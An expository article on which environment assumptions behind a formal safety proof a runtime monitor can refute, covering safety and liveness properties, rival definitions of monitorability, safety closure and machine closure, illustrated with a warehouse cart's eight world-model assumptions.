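# Which assumptions behind a safety proof can a runtime monitor refute?

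## Safety proofs, their assumptions about the world, and monitors

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system never does something its designers want to rule out, such as a robot running into a person. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that produces these proofs, starts from a description of the system in a formal language and shows that every behaviour that fits the description is safe. For a sorting program, the description can cover nearly everything that matters. A robot moves among people, doors and wet floors that its designers did not build, so its description must also include assumptions about the environment, such as how fast people walk and how often a sensor drops out. These assumptions come from a formal description of the environment called the world model.

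A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside the system, observes what happens, and raises an alarm when an assumption turns out to be false. How well this works depends at least as much on the logical form of the assumption as on the sensors.

### What a safety proof states

Write M for the set of behaviours the system can produce, A for the set of behaviours in which the environment does what the proof assumes, and S for the set of safe behaviours. A behaviour is one complete run, with everything that the system and its surroundings do in it. The proof establishes

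M ∩ A ⊆ S

or in words: every behaviour that the system can produce and that also fits the assumptions is safe. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, use this form to define when a component satisfies a contract, which for them is a pair of an assumption and a promise. They also give two equivalent forms. One is M ∩ (A ∩ ¬S) = ∅, which describes what a search for counterexamples looks for: a run that the system can produce, that fits the assumptions and that is unsafe. The other is M ⊆ S ∪ ¬A, and it makes plain that a run outside A is compatible with the proof whatever happens in it.

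A warehouse cart drives at 2 m/s and must never touch a person while it is moving. Under full braking it stops in 1 second, after rolling 1 metre. If nobody moves faster than 2 m/s, a person covers at most 2 metres in that second, so a cart that brakes fully whenever somebody comes within 3 metres has stopped by the time anybody can reach it. In this small safety proof, the braking rule determines M, A is the assumed limit on people's speed, and S is the absence of contact while the cart is moving.

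If somebody runs towards the cart at 5 m/s, they could cover 5 metres while it brakes, so the 3-metre margin is too short. The proof is still correct, but this run lies outside A. If the same person runs away from the cart instead, that run also lies outside A, but nobody gets hurt. So when an assumption is false, the proof no longer rules out harm, but harm doesn't necessarily follow.

Assuming more makes a safety proof easier. If no behaviour satisfies the assumptions, A is empty, so M ∩ A is also empty and the inclusion holds for every system, including a cart that steers at people. Benveniste and colleagues accordingly rank one contract above another when it assumes less and promises more.

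### Why the proof leaves A open

The proof that M ∩ A ⊆ S does not show that A is true of the actual warehouse. The inclusion is a relation between three sets, and it holds whether or not today's run lies in A. One can try to derive A from a richer model, say the 2 m/s bound from a warehouse rule against running, but that derivation assumes that people obey the rule, which is just as open to doubt. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) lists the two obligations separately: a valid implementation satisfies "A implies G", where G is the guarantee, and a valid environment satisfies A.

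Assumptions about other machines are a partial exception, because a machine, unlike a person or a floor, can come with a specification and a proof that it meets it. If the cart in the next aisle is proved to keep to its lane, the first cart's proof can build on that. But components that make assumptions about one another can all break their guarantees at once, each excused by another's breach. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) gives two conditions that are, in its setting, necessary and sufficient for such local guarantees to add up to one for the whole network. What a group of agents assumes about a neighbour must follow from the neighbour's own specification, and no chain of assumptions that the agents are able to violate may lead back to where it began.

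Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe an assumption as the bridge between an abstract guarantee, which holds for a model, and an operational guarantee, which holds for the physical system. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Of the labels they attached to these assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling, such as the choice of abstraction, and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, a small share given how much a robot's safety depends on detecting obstacles. They suspect that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it, in which case nobody would know to monitor that assumption.

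Engineers can test A before deployment. Measuring walking speeds for a month gives good evidence about that month, but weaker evidence about how fast people will move in the first fire drill. Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, separates three things a designer may not know about the environment: the values of parameters in a model whose form is right, the dynamics (how the known quantities change), and which quantities and agents exist. Estimating from data helps with the parameters. Seshia considers the other two much harder, and for these he proposes working backwards from the system to find assumptions under which it would be safe and which it can check while running.

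His example is a self-driving car at 20 m/s that passes a slow queue in the next lane, from which any car may pull out. With a braking distance of 40 metres, he calculates that the first car in the queue must drift sideways at less than 1 m/s and the second at less than 0.5 m/s. Cars beyond the braking distance don't matter. The self-driving car's lidar, a laser range sensor, can check both limits every few milliseconds.

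Seshia's example contains an error in M, the description of the car itself, that a monitor comparing sideways speeds with the published limits would not reveal. Seshia gives the car 2 seconds to stop, but a car that starts at 20 m/s and slows down on the way needs more than 2 seconds to cover 40 metres (4 seconds under constant braking). The queue then has more time to drift across, so the limits ought to be lower.

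*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) studies robots similar to the warehouse cart. It proves them safe in a model where obstacles have a maximum speed, and adds a monitor that compares the measured speed with that maximum. The monitor comes from a method that Mitsch and Platzer developed in *ModelPlex* (2016), on the premise that every model deviates from the real world somewhere. The method derives the monitor from the verified model by automatic proof, which removes the risk of a programmer mistranslating the assumption.

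An alarm is useful only if it leaves time to act. The cart takes one second to brake, during which it travels 1 metre and the 5 m/s runner covers 5, so the monitor must detect the runner more than 6 metres away for the cart to stop in time. An alarm at 4 metres would be correct but too late. Seshia therefore wants the assumption to fail well before the safety requirement does. He also wants the resources needed for checking to grow more slowly than the record, and ideally not at all. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes timeliness part of the documentation: each monitored assumption should come with the signal that tracks it, the threshold, the required response with its deadline, and the authority that resolves the event.

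### Traces, properties and verdicts

A monitor receives a sequence of observations, called frames. In the cart example, each frame records the cart's state and latest command, whether the sensor signal is present, whether the floor is dry, and which doors the cart has requested and which have opened. It also records where people are, how fast they move, and whom the cart's detector reported. Ceiling cameras supply people's positions, so the record shows whom the detector missed. Many real deployments lack observations this good.

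A **trace** is the infinite sequence of observations σ₀σ₁σ₂… that a run produces, and a **prefix** is a finite initial piece of it, σ₀…σₙ. Real carts eventually stop running, but the proof does not fix a last observation, and with infinite traces it doesn't need to. The monitor always has only a prefix. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) stresses that the behaviour is still infinite and only the observation of it is finite.

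A **property** is a set of traces. "Nobody moves faster than 2 m/s" is the set of all traces in which every speed on record is at most 2 m/s. A **monitor** for a property P is a program that reads a trace as it grows and issues a **verdict** after each observation:

- *false* if no continuation of the prefix lies in P
- *true* if every continuation lies in P
- *?* if some continuations lie in P and others do not

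The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that a definite verdict is permanent. Suppose the verdict after a prefix u is *false*, which means that no continuation of u lies in P. If further observations v arrive, every continuation of uv is also a continuation of u, so the verdict after uv is also *false*. The argument for *true* is the same. A "?" verdict, however, can become definite at the next frame or remain "?" forever.

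The lecture notes define verdicts relative to a known system, so they count only continuations that the system can produce. This makes sense for checking a program against a specification, but a monitor that checks a world model has to admit continuations that the model excludes. Otherwise, if the model contains no runners, the monitor discards every continuation with a runner in it, and the verdict on the speed limit is *true* before the cart has moved.

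The theory of which properties a monitor can settle is called monitorability. AI researchers also use the word, in an unrelated sense, for the legibility of a language model's chain of thought. When an assumption concerns probabilities, an alarm with a bounded chance of being false replaces the three verdicts. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) construct monitors of this kind in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*.

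All of this depends on what an observation contains. If a shelf can topple onto the aisle but no frame records shelves, no property of these traces concerns shelves. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that better calibration of a learned world model's probabilities cannot recover a hazard that the model does not represent.

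### "Always" and "eventually"

Temporal logic is a notation for properties of traces. Two of its operators suffice for the cart:

- □p, "always p", holds if p is true now and at every later moment. Example: □(lamp on) means that the cart's warning lamp never goes out.
- ◇p, "eventually p", holds if p is true now or at some later moment. Example: ◇(at the loading bay) means that the cart gets there at some point, with no deadline.

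Kanno and colleagues, like many others, write G for □ and F for ◇. The operators can be nested, and their order changes the meaning. □◇p means that at every moment, p is true then or at some later moment, so p is true infinitely often. ◇□p means that from some moment on, p is always true. A lamp that blinks forever satisfies □◇(lamp on) but violates ◇□(lamp on).

### The cart's eight assumptions

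The miniature proof above used one assumption. A proof for the whole cart, with its sensors, doors and detector, cites eight:

- **W1.** Nobody moves faster than 2 m/s: □(speed ≤ 2).
- **W2.** After every sensor dropout the signal eventually returns: □(dropout → ◇signal).
- **W3.** From some moment on the floor stays dry: ◇□dry.
- **W4.** A door requested infinitely often opens infinitely often: □◇request → □◇open.
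- **W5.** At each frame, whatever has happened before, the detector misses a visible person with probability at most 0.01.
- **W6.** The long-run share of missed frames is at most 1%.
- **W7.** The same command in the same state gives the same motion.
- **W8.** From every state that can arise, a stop without contact remains possible.

W5 and W6 look alike but support different conclusions. W5 bounds the chance of a miss at each frame regardless of the earlier frames, so the chance that the detector misses a visible person in three given consecutive frames is at most 0.01³, or one in a million. W6 gives no such bound. Suppose a person is in view the whole time, and the detector repeatedly misses them for 100 frames and then detects them for the next 9,900. This detector satisfies W6, but at ten frames per second it misses the person for ten seconds at a stretch, during which the cart travels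 20 metres. Using W5 changes "never" in the proof's conclusion to "with at most a stated probability", so the proof needs a probabilistic counterpart of M ∩ A ⊆ S.

W1 to W4 and W6 are properties in the sense defined above, because each is either true or false of any whole infinite trace. W5, W7 and W8 fit that definition less easily. W5 concerns the probabilities behind the observations, W7 compares one occasion with another (possibly in a different run), and W8 concerns stops that the cart could make but may never make. In *The Algebra of Contracts*, Incer Romeo (2022) notes that ordinary assume-guarantee contracts allow only sets of traces as assumptions, and extends the theory because some requirements, including several from computer security, do not take that form.

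Li and colleagues excluded non-falsifiable assumptions, such as "the environment behaves reasonably", from their survey. All eight of the cart's assumptions would qualify for inclusion, since for each of them we can describe a warehouse in which it fails. It remains open whether a monitor in that warehouse, with only the frames up to now, could ever report the failure.

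## When a finite trace refutes an assumption

A monitor can report that W1 has failed in the frame that shows somebody moving faster than 2 m/s, but it can never report a failure of W2 in which the signal drops out and never returns, however long the monitor runs.

### Bad prefixes, safety and liveness

A finite trace u is a **bad prefix** of a property P if no continuation of u lies in P, and a **good prefix** if every continuation does. A monitor's verdict is *false* exactly when the observed trace is a bad prefix, which refutes P, and *true* exactly when it is a good prefix, which confirms P.

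Suppose one frame shows somebody at 2.5 m/s. No later frame can make W1 true of this trace, so every prefix that contains the frame is bad. Any trace that violates W1 contains such a frame, so every violation of W1 has a bad prefix. W1 has no good prefixes, because somebody could always start running in the next frame.

W2 has no bad prefixes. However long the signal has been out, it may still return in the next frame and stay, which would make W2 true of the whole trace. W2 has no good prefixes either, because a permanent dropout may begin in the next frame. A monitor for W2 therefore outputs "?" after every frame of every run, unless its designer adds provisional verdicts that later frames can overturn. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* makes the same argument about the textbook requirement that every request is eventually acknowledged, which has the same form as W2.

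Three kinds of property follow from these definitions:

- P is a **safety property** if every trace outside P has a bad prefix.
- P is a **liveness property** if it has no bad prefix, or in other words if every finite trace has a continuation in P.
- P is a **guarantee property**, also called a co-safety property, if every trace in P has a good prefix.

W1 is a safety property and W2 is a liveness property. "Door 3 opens at some point", or ◇(door 3 open), is both a guarantee property and a liveness property. The frame in which the door opens confirms the property, and no finite trace can refute it, since the door may open later. The bad prefixes of P are the good prefixes of its negation ¬P, so P is a safety property exactly when ¬P is a guarantee property.

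Here "safety" describes a property's logical form, not danger. "The floor is never dry" is a safety property, but W2 isn't one, even though a cart that has lost its sensor signal may well hit somebody.

### The safety closure

The **safety closure** of P, written cl(P), is the set of all traces that have no bad prefix of P. At every moment in such a trace, the frames so far are still compatible with P. The closure contains every trace in P, because a trace in P cannot have a bad prefix. It may also contain traces whose violation of P cannot be detected from any finite prefix.

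P and cl(P) have the same bad prefixes. If u is a bad prefix of P, then every trace that begins with u lies outside cl(P) by definition, so u is also a bad prefix of cl(P). Conversely, if no continuation of u lies in cl(P), then none lies in its subset P.

The set cl(P) is a safety property, since any trace outside it has a bad prefix of P, which is also a bad prefix of cl(P). It is also the smallest safety property that contains P. Let Q be any such property. A trace outside Q has a bad prefix of Q, which is also a bad prefix of P because P ⊆ Q. The trace therefore lies outside cl(P), so cl(P) ⊆ Q.

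P and its safety closure cl(P) have the same bad prefixes, so on every trace, monitors for P and cl(P) either output *false* at the same frame or never output it. When a safety proof assumes A, a monitor can therefore test only cl(A). If a run lies in cl(A) but outside A, the assumption is false and no monitor will ever report it, however good its sensors are.

Alpern and Schneider proved in 1985 that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof takes only a few lines. Let

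L = P ∪ ¬cl(P)

Then cl(P) ∩ L = P, because P is a subset of cl(P) and no trace in ¬cl(P) is in cl(P). We still need to show that L is a liveness property, meaning that every finite trace u has a continuation in L. If u has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. Otherwise, u is a bad prefix of P, so all its continuations are in ¬cl(P) and hence in L.

The safety part of "W1 and W2" is W1. A finite trace in which nobody has exceeded 2 m/s can continue with everyone staying within that limit and a steady signal, so it isn't a bad prefix. The liveness part L is "if W1 holds, then W2 holds".

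*The Infinite, in Finite Time*, which Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor published in August 2026, derives Alpern and Schneider's theorem by starting with what a finite trace can confirm. It takes the traces of P that have a good prefix, which form the largest guarantee property inside P, and shows that the remaining traces form a property with no good prefix. Every property is therefore the union of a guarantee property and a property that no finite trace can confirm. Taking complements then gives the theorem.

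### Safety and liveness as closed and dense sets

Alpern and Schneider's own proof used topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness and limits, and much of the literature on monitoring uses its vocabulary. The idea is to define a distance between traces. If two different traces agree on their first n frames and differ in the next one, their distance is

d(σ, τ) = 2⁻ⁿ

Two traces that differ in the first frame are at distance 1, and two that first differ in the eleventh frame are at distance 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. A monitor observes only a finite prefix of a trace, which determines the trace to within a distance that shrinks as the prefix grows.

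With this distance, three standard notions of topology match the three kinds of property:

- A set is *open* if each of its members has some small distance within which all other traces belong to the set as well. The traces within a small distance of σ are the continuations of some prefix of σ, so this prefix is good. Open sets are the guarantee properties.
- A set is *closed* if it contains every trace that its members approach arbitrarily closely. Closed sets are the safety properties.
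- A set is *dense* if its members come arbitrarily close to every trace whatsoever. Dense sets are the liveness properties.

W2 is an example of a set that is not closed. Let τ be a trace in which the signal drops out at frame 0 and never returns, and let τₙ be the same trace except that the signal returns at frame n and stays. Each τₙ satisfies W2. The distance between τₙ and τ is 2⁻ⁿ, so the traces τₙ converge to τ, which violates W2. Every prefix of τ that a monitor observes is also a prefix of infinitely many τₙ, all of which satisfy W2.

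The safety closure cl(P), which topologists call the closure, consists of P together with all such limits. In *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024), Amjad and his co-authors conjectured that a characterisation of safety and liveness by prefixes agrees with the topological one, and they proved it in the 2026 version of the paper.

### Always, sometimes and never refutable

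Havelund and Peled (2023), in *Monitorability for Runtime Verification*, classify properties by the verdicts that a finite prefix can justify. In their terminology a property is always, sometimes or never finitely refutable:

- *Always refutable*: every violation has a bad prefix. These are the safety properties.
- *Sometimes refutable*: some violations have a bad prefix and others do not.
- *Never refutable*: no bad prefix exists. These are the liveness properties.

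The property that contains every trace has no violations, so it counts as both always and never refutable, but nobody needs to monitor it. The same three grades apply to confirmation by good prefixes. All nine combinations of refutation and confirmation grades occur, as the following warehouse examples show.

| | Always confirmable | Sometimes confirmable | Never confirmable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refutable | The floor is dry in the first frame | The floor is dry in the first frame, or W1 holds | W1 |
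| Sometimes refutable | The floor is dry in the first frame, and door 3 opens at some point | If the floor is dry in the first frame, W1 holds; if not, door 3 opens at some point | W1 and W2 |
| Never refutable | Door 3 opens at some point | Door 3 opens at some point, or W2 holds | W2 |

"W1 and W2" is the entry most likely to mislead an engineer. Suppose the proof cites the conjunction as a single assumption, and its monitor has raised no alarm for a year. This shows that nobody was recorded exceeding 2 m/s that year, but it is no evidence for W2, because the monitor would have given the same verdicts if the signal had dropped out in the first minute and never returned.

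*An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties*, by Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, gives a similar example. Their system produces three events, failure, success and recovery, and the property requires that failure never occurs and that success eventually does. One failure refutes the property. An endless run of recoveries also violates it, but has no bad prefix, since a success may still follow.

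Listing the assumptions separately shows which ones the monitor covers, but monitoring them separately can miss bad prefixes. Suppose the proof also assumes that once the door to the wash bay has opened, the floor becomes wet again and again. No finite trace refutes this, since the floor may always become wet later. No finite trace refutes W3 either, which says that from some moment on the floor stays dry. But if the wash-bay door opens, the two assumptions can't both be true, so every prefix in which it opens is a bad prefix of their conjunction. Two separate monitors would output "?" forever, while a monitor for the conjunction would raise an alarm as soon as the door opened. So it is better to build one monitor for all the assumptions together, and to work out whether each assumption is refutable on its own when deciding what the absence of an alarm means.

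Peled and Havelund's *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability* provides algorithms that determine, before and during a run, which verdicts a monitor can still reach.

### The rival definitions of "monitorable"

Most of the literature instead sorts properties by whether they are monitorable, a term with no agreed definition. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) found in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* that many published definitions classify the same property differently, even after adjusting for their different formalisms.

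Pnueli and Zaks (2006) defined the notion relative to what has happened so far. A property is monitorable after a finite trace u if u has some finite continuation that is a good or a bad prefix. To turn this into a statement about the property alone, one has to say for which u it should hold, and people have read it both ways. Together with a stricter requirement, this gives three definitions:

- A property is **weakly monitorable** if it is monitorable after some finite trace. This amounts to having at least one good or bad prefix.
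- A property is **monitorable** in the classical sense if it is monitorable after every finite trace.
- A property is **strongly monitorable** if every infinite trace has a good or a bad prefix, so that the monitor always reaches a definite verdict in the end.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart give the classical definition of monitorability. They call a finite trace an *ugly prefix* if none of its finite continuations is good or bad, and they call a property monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. A prefix with the verdict "?" need not be ugly. As long as door 3 has stayed shut, the verdict on "door 3 opens at some point" is "?", but the next frame may settle it. For W2, every prefix is ugly.

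W1 is monitorable under the classical definition, because after any prefix a runner may appear and allow the monitor to reach a definite verdict. It is not strongly monitorable, because the monitor never reaches a definite verdict on a run in which nobody ever speeds. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* proves that the strongly monitorable properties are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties, such as "Nobody exceeds 2 m/s in the first thousand frames".

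For the step from classical to weak, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, give an example with four events e₁ to e₄:

(e₁ ∧ ◇e₂) ∨ (e₃ ∧ □◇e₄)

If the run starts with e₁, a later e₂ confirms the property. If it starts with e₃, the property holds exactly when e₄ occurs infinitely often, which no finite trace can settle. This makes e₃ an ugly prefix, and the property is weakly monitorable but not monitorable. Ferrando and Cardoso don't think such properties should be discarded. They propose monitors that stop when they detect an ugly prefix, which frees memory and processing time on machines such as the nuclear inspection rover in their example. W2 is not even weakly monitorable.

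Under the classical definition, negations, disjunctions and conjunctions of monitorable properties are also monitorable. For "P and Q", this holds because any prefix can be extended until P is settled and, if P is settled as true, extended further until Q is settled. A conjunction of weakly monitorable properties, however, may not be weakly monitorable. For example, "the floor is dry in the second frame, or the signal is present infinitely often" is weakly monitorable, and so is the same property with "wet" in place of "dry". Their conjunction is equivalent to "the signal is present infinitely often", which has no good or bad prefix.

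Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, proves that deciding whether a property is monitorable in the classical sense is PSPACE-complete when the property is given by a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite sequences. A polynomial-time method for all such automata is therefore unlikely to exist, but there is one for deterministic automata.

Aceto and colleagues approach the matter from what a user can expect of a monitor. They insist that a monitor be *sound*, which means that no verdict contradicts the property. Any property has a sound monitor, because a monitor that never issues a definite verdict is sound. They then add requirements of increasing strength:

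- *Informative*: the monitor reaches a definite verdict on at least one trace.
- *Persistently informative*: after every finite trace, a definite verdict is still possible.
- *Partially complete*: the monitor rejects every violating trace, or it accepts every satisfying one.
- *Complete*: the monitor does both.

Informative monitors correspond to one reading of Pnueli and Zaks and to weak monitorability, and persistently informative monitors correspond to the other reading and to classical monitorability. Partial completeness lies between the classical and strong definitions and covers safety and guarantee properties. The property above, "failure never occurs, and success eventually does", shows that partial completeness is stricter than the classical definition. The property has a persistently informative monitor because a failure can refute it after any prefix. But the endless run of recoveries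 violates it without a bad prefix, and a run that satisfies it has no good prefix because a failure may still follow.

The journal version of the paper also treats violations and satisfactions separately at the informative levels, as assumptions require. On infinite traces, an assumption is always refutable if some sound monitor rejects every violation, and it has at least one bad prefix if some sound monitor rejects at least one trace. Aceto and colleagues say that a monitor checking whether the input to a critical component satisfies its boundary conditions has to identify all violations. A monitor for the assumptions of a safety proof serves much the same purpose. Weaker guarantees can be enough for someone who only wants to catch a few more bugs.

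Unlike the cart's setting, theirs allows runs to end. A complete monitor would therefore need a verdict on the run that stops before its first event, and because verdicts are permanent, it would have to give every other run the same verdict. So only the property that contains every run and the one that contains none have complete monitors. With infinite traces, "the floor is dry in the first frame" has one too, but using infinite traces assumes that another frame always arrives.

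### The boundary of a property

Diekert and Leucker found in 2014 that the classical definition of monitorability can be stated exactly in terms of topology. The **boundary** of P is the set of traces that have neither a good nor a bad prefix, so a monitor for P outputs "?" forever on them. Camerlo and Dagnino (2026), in *The Complexity of Being Monitorable*, restate the result for arbitrary topological spaces, where a set is monitorable if and only if its boundary has an empty interior. For traces, this means that no finite trace has all its continuations in the boundary.

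The proof has two cases. If u is an ugly prefix, no continuation of u reaches a good or bad prefix, so all continuations of u lie in the boundary. If u is not ugly, it has a finite continuation that is good or bad, and the traces that begin with this continuation lie outside the boundary.

The other two definitions also use the boundary. A property is strongly monitorable if its boundary is empty, and weakly monitorable if its boundary does not contain every trace. The boundary of W1 is the set of runs without a speeding person, which is W1 itself. The boundary of W2 is the set of all traces.

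Bauer reports that Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier first concluded that the monitorable properties are exactly the *obligation properties*, the Boolean combinations of safety and guarantee properties, and later corrected themselves. One half of the claim is true, namely that every obligation property is monitorable. Every safety property is monitorable because a finite trace either has a violating continuation, which eventually reaches a bad prefix, or has none, in which case it is a good prefix. Guarantee properties are monitorable because they are the negations of safety properties, and Boolean combinations preserve monitorability.

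Not every monitorable property is a Boolean combination of safety and guarantee properties. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* gives a general recipe for counterexamples, which in the warehouse produces the property "the signal is present infinitely often, or door 3 opens at some point". This property is monitorable because door 3 may open after any prefix and confirm it. If it were a Boolean combination of safety and guarantee properties, it would remain one when we allowed only frames in which door 3 is shut. But with only those frames, it is equivalent to "the signal is present infinitely often", which is not monitorable and so can't be such a combination.

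Camerlo and Dagnino give the correct condition, which is that a property is monitorable exactly when it is the union of a guarantee property and a *nowhere dense* set. A set N of traces is nowhere dense if every finite trace can be extended to a finite trace that no trace in N begins with. In the counterexample, the guarantee property is "door 3 opens at some point", and N contains the traces in which the door stays shut and the signal is present infinitely often. Once the door opens, the trace can no longer be in N. N can be arbitrarily complicated, because every subset of a nowhere dense set is also nowhere dense.

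Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor checked their definitions and proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. The development has more than 2,900 lines and covers the decomposition theorem, the boundary characterisations and the ordering of the definitions, including the result that obligation properties form a strictly smaller class than monitorable ones. This makes the results more reliable, which matters given the history of the obligation claim, but formal checking can't establish which of the definitions is the useful one.

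### Why "monitorable" is the wrong test for an assumption

Suppose the cart's proof assumes that door 3 opens at some point. This assumption has the form ◇p and is monitorable by the classical definition, because after any finite trace the door may still open, which would show that the assumption is true. Ferrando and Cardoso construct the monitor for such a formula. It has two states, with the outputs "?" and *true*, so it can confirm the assumption but never refute it. If the door is permanently blocked before it ever opens, the assumption is false, but the monitor outputs "?" for the rest of the run. Confirmation has some value, because it removes an open question from the proof. However, an engineer who monitors an assumption mainly wants to know when it fails.

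This result follows because the definitions treat good and bad prefixes alike. A property and its negation have the same boundary, so all three definitions classify them the same way. For example, "door 3 never opens" and its negation, "door 3 opens at some point", are both monitorable, although the first is always refutable and the second never is.

An unmonitorable assumption also passes the test when it is joined to a monitorable one. W2 is not even weakly monitorable, but "W1 and W2" is monitorable in the classical sense, since a runner may refute it after any prefix. It has the same boundary as W1, so no definition based on the boundary alone can distinguish the two. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (2015) points out that any property is monitorable if the alphabet of observations contains a letter that never occurs in the property's traces. An engineer could add a fault code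 to the frame format that the hardware never emits, and replace W2 by "W2 holds and the fault code never appears". The new assumption is monitorable, but the monitor still cannot detect a permanent dropout.

The test can also reject an assumption that is worth monitoring. The assumption "If the floor is dry in the first frame, W1 holds; if not, W2 holds" isn't monitorable, because a wet first frame is an ugly prefix. But when the first frame is dry, a monitor catches every violation.

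*The Infinite, in Finite Time* defines a class closer to what an assumption needs. It calls a property *bad monitorable* if it has at least one bad prefix or contains every trace. This rules out "door 3 opens at some point" but still admits "W1 and W2". The failures a monitor would miss, because no finite trace reveals them, are the traces that lie in the closure cl(P) of an assumption P but outside P itself. For W1 there are none. For "W1 and W2" they are the runs in which nobody speeds and the signal eventually drops out for good, and for W2 alone they are all the runs in which the signal eventually drops out for good.

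## Which part of an assumption a safety proof needs

Many safety proofs do not need the part of an assumption that no finite trace can refute. A collision happens in a particular frame, and an assumption about the long run often does not restrict what can happen up to that frame. Some long-run assumptions do, because together with the description of the system they rule out a finite event that they do not mention.

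### The closure result

Take M, A and S to be sets of traces, and let S be a safety property. The result depends on one condition:

**(C)** Every prefix of a trace in M ∩ cl(A) is also a prefix of a trace in M ∩ A.

In other words, as long as a run fits M and the refutable part of A, it can still continue in a way that fits M and all of A. The result is:

If M ∩ A ⊆ S and (C) holds, then M ∩ cl(A) ⊆ S.

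Suppose for contradiction that some trace σ in M ∩ cl(A) lies outside S. Since S is a safety property, σ begins with a bad prefix u of S. By (C), some trace τ in M ∩ A also begins with u. The original proof shows that τ is in S, but no trace that begins with u is in S, so σ cannot exist.

Suppose the cart stops whenever its signal drops out, and its safety proof assumes W1 (nobody exceeds 2 m/s) and W2 (the signal always returns). The closure of "W1 and W2" is W1, because any finite trace that respects W1 can continue with W1 intact and a steady signal. The cart can follow its braking rules throughout such a continuation, so (C) holds, and W1 alone guarantees that the moving cart touches nobody. Being unable to monitor W2 therefore doesn't weaken the safety guarantee. If the cart instead kept driving during dropouts, W2 wouldn't make it safe, because an hour-long dropout still satisfies W2.

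The same argument removes W3, W4 and W6. Any finite trace that satisfies W1 can continue with a dry floor, doors that open on request and a detector that misses nobody, so the closure of all five assumptions together is still W1. As long as M leaves the environment free to behave this way, a proof of "no contact" that uses all five needs only W1. The argument doesn't apply to goals that are not safety properties, such as "the cart eventually reaches the loading bay". If W2 is false, a cart that stops during dropouts may never arrive.

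No weaker condition than (C) would work for every S. If (C) fails, some trace σ in M ∩ cl(A) has a prefix u that no trace in M ∩ A begins with. Let S be the property "the run does not begin with u". S is a safety property that contains M ∩ A, but σ violates it.

### Machine closure

Condition (C) comes from work on concurrent programs. In *Appraising fairness in languages for distributed programming*, Apt, Francez and Katz (1988) studied fairness assumptions, which exclude runs where a program keeps neglecting one of its options. They call a notion of fairness *feasible* if, for every program, every finite beginning of a run can be extended to a fair run. They required this because a scheduler picks the program's next action without foreseeing the rest of the run, so it must not be able to end up "painting itself into a corner" where no fair continuation is left.

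Their example of an unfeasible fairness notion uses a program that starts from x = 1 and adds 1 to x at every step. Each step uses either option a, which is always available, or option b, which is available only when x is a multiple of 3. The notion requires the program to choose both options equally often. Since b is available in only one step out of three, no run is fair.

Apt and colleagues mention as a known fact that fairness assumptions do not affect safety properties. This holds for feasible assumptions because, by the argument above, every finite trace of the program extends to a fair run, so a safety property that holds in all fair runs holds in all runs. The claim is false for the program with options a and b, which has no fair runs. One can therefore prove vacuously that x never exceeds 10 in any fair run, although x grows forever.

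Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, gave the condition the name that most of the later literature uses. They describe a system by a state machine, which generates a safety property M, and a supplementary property L, which usually adds liveness requirements. The description is **machine closed** if

M = cl(M ∩ L)

so that L rules out no finite behaviour that the state machine allows. A contributor to *Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*, an online discussion thread, gives a tiny example where this fails. The number x starts at 1 or 2 and can only double, and L requires that x eventually equals 17. No power of 2 equals 17, so L excludes every run from the very first frame.

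When M is a safety property, (C) holds exactly when the pair consisting of M ∩ cl(A) and A is machine closed. The closure result is then a simple case of a theorem by Abadi and Lamport on separate safety proofs. One description implements another when every visible behaviour of the first is also a visible behaviour of the second. Under the theorem, if the first description implements the second, the first is machine closed, and the second meets a restriction on hidden variables, then the first's state machine alone implements the second's state machine.

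Lamport (2000), in *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, argues that machine closure is the only sensible definition of fairness that doesn't depend on a particular specification language, and examines which common forms of assumption are machine closed with a given system. Strong fairness for an action requires that if the action is possible infinitely often, it happens infinitely often. Any finite or countable collection of such requirements on the system's own actions is machine closed with the system. An unconditional requirement that an action happen infinitely often may not be, because the system may reach a state after which the action is impossible.

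W4 lies between these two forms. Its premise is that the cart requests the door infinitely often, not that the door can open infinitely often. Lamport gives an exact criterion for assumptions of this kind, for systems that may halt at any point. From every reachable state in which the request is active, the system must still be able to reach either an opening of the door or a state without the request. A cart fails this criterion if it can block the door by parking against it and never withdraws its request after doing so.

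### A door that nobody may lock

In the following example, (C) fails and the proof depends on that failure. Suppose a supervisor can lock door 3, and locking it sends the cart on a detour through an aisle full of people. In M, the description of the cart and the building, contact can occur only after "lock", and door 3 never opens after "lock". The assumption A is that door 3 opens infinitely often. S is "no contact".

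The inclusion M ∩ A ⊆ S holds because a locked door would never open again, which contradicts A. So nobody locks the door, and without "lock" there is no contact.

The proof fails if we replace A with its closure, cl(A). Every finite trace can continue with door 3 opening again and again, so A is a liveness property and cl(A) contains every trace. M ∩ cl(A) is therefore just M, which includes runs in which the supervisor locks the door and the cart then hits somebody.

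A prefix that contains "lock" refutes neither M nor A, because the door may then stay shut forever, which is compatible with M, or open infinitely often, which is compatible with A. No continuation does both, so the prefix is a bad prefix of M ∩ A. Separate monitors for M and A would both output "?" even when the cart hit somebody, whereas a joint monitor would raise an alarm as soon as the supervisor locked the door.

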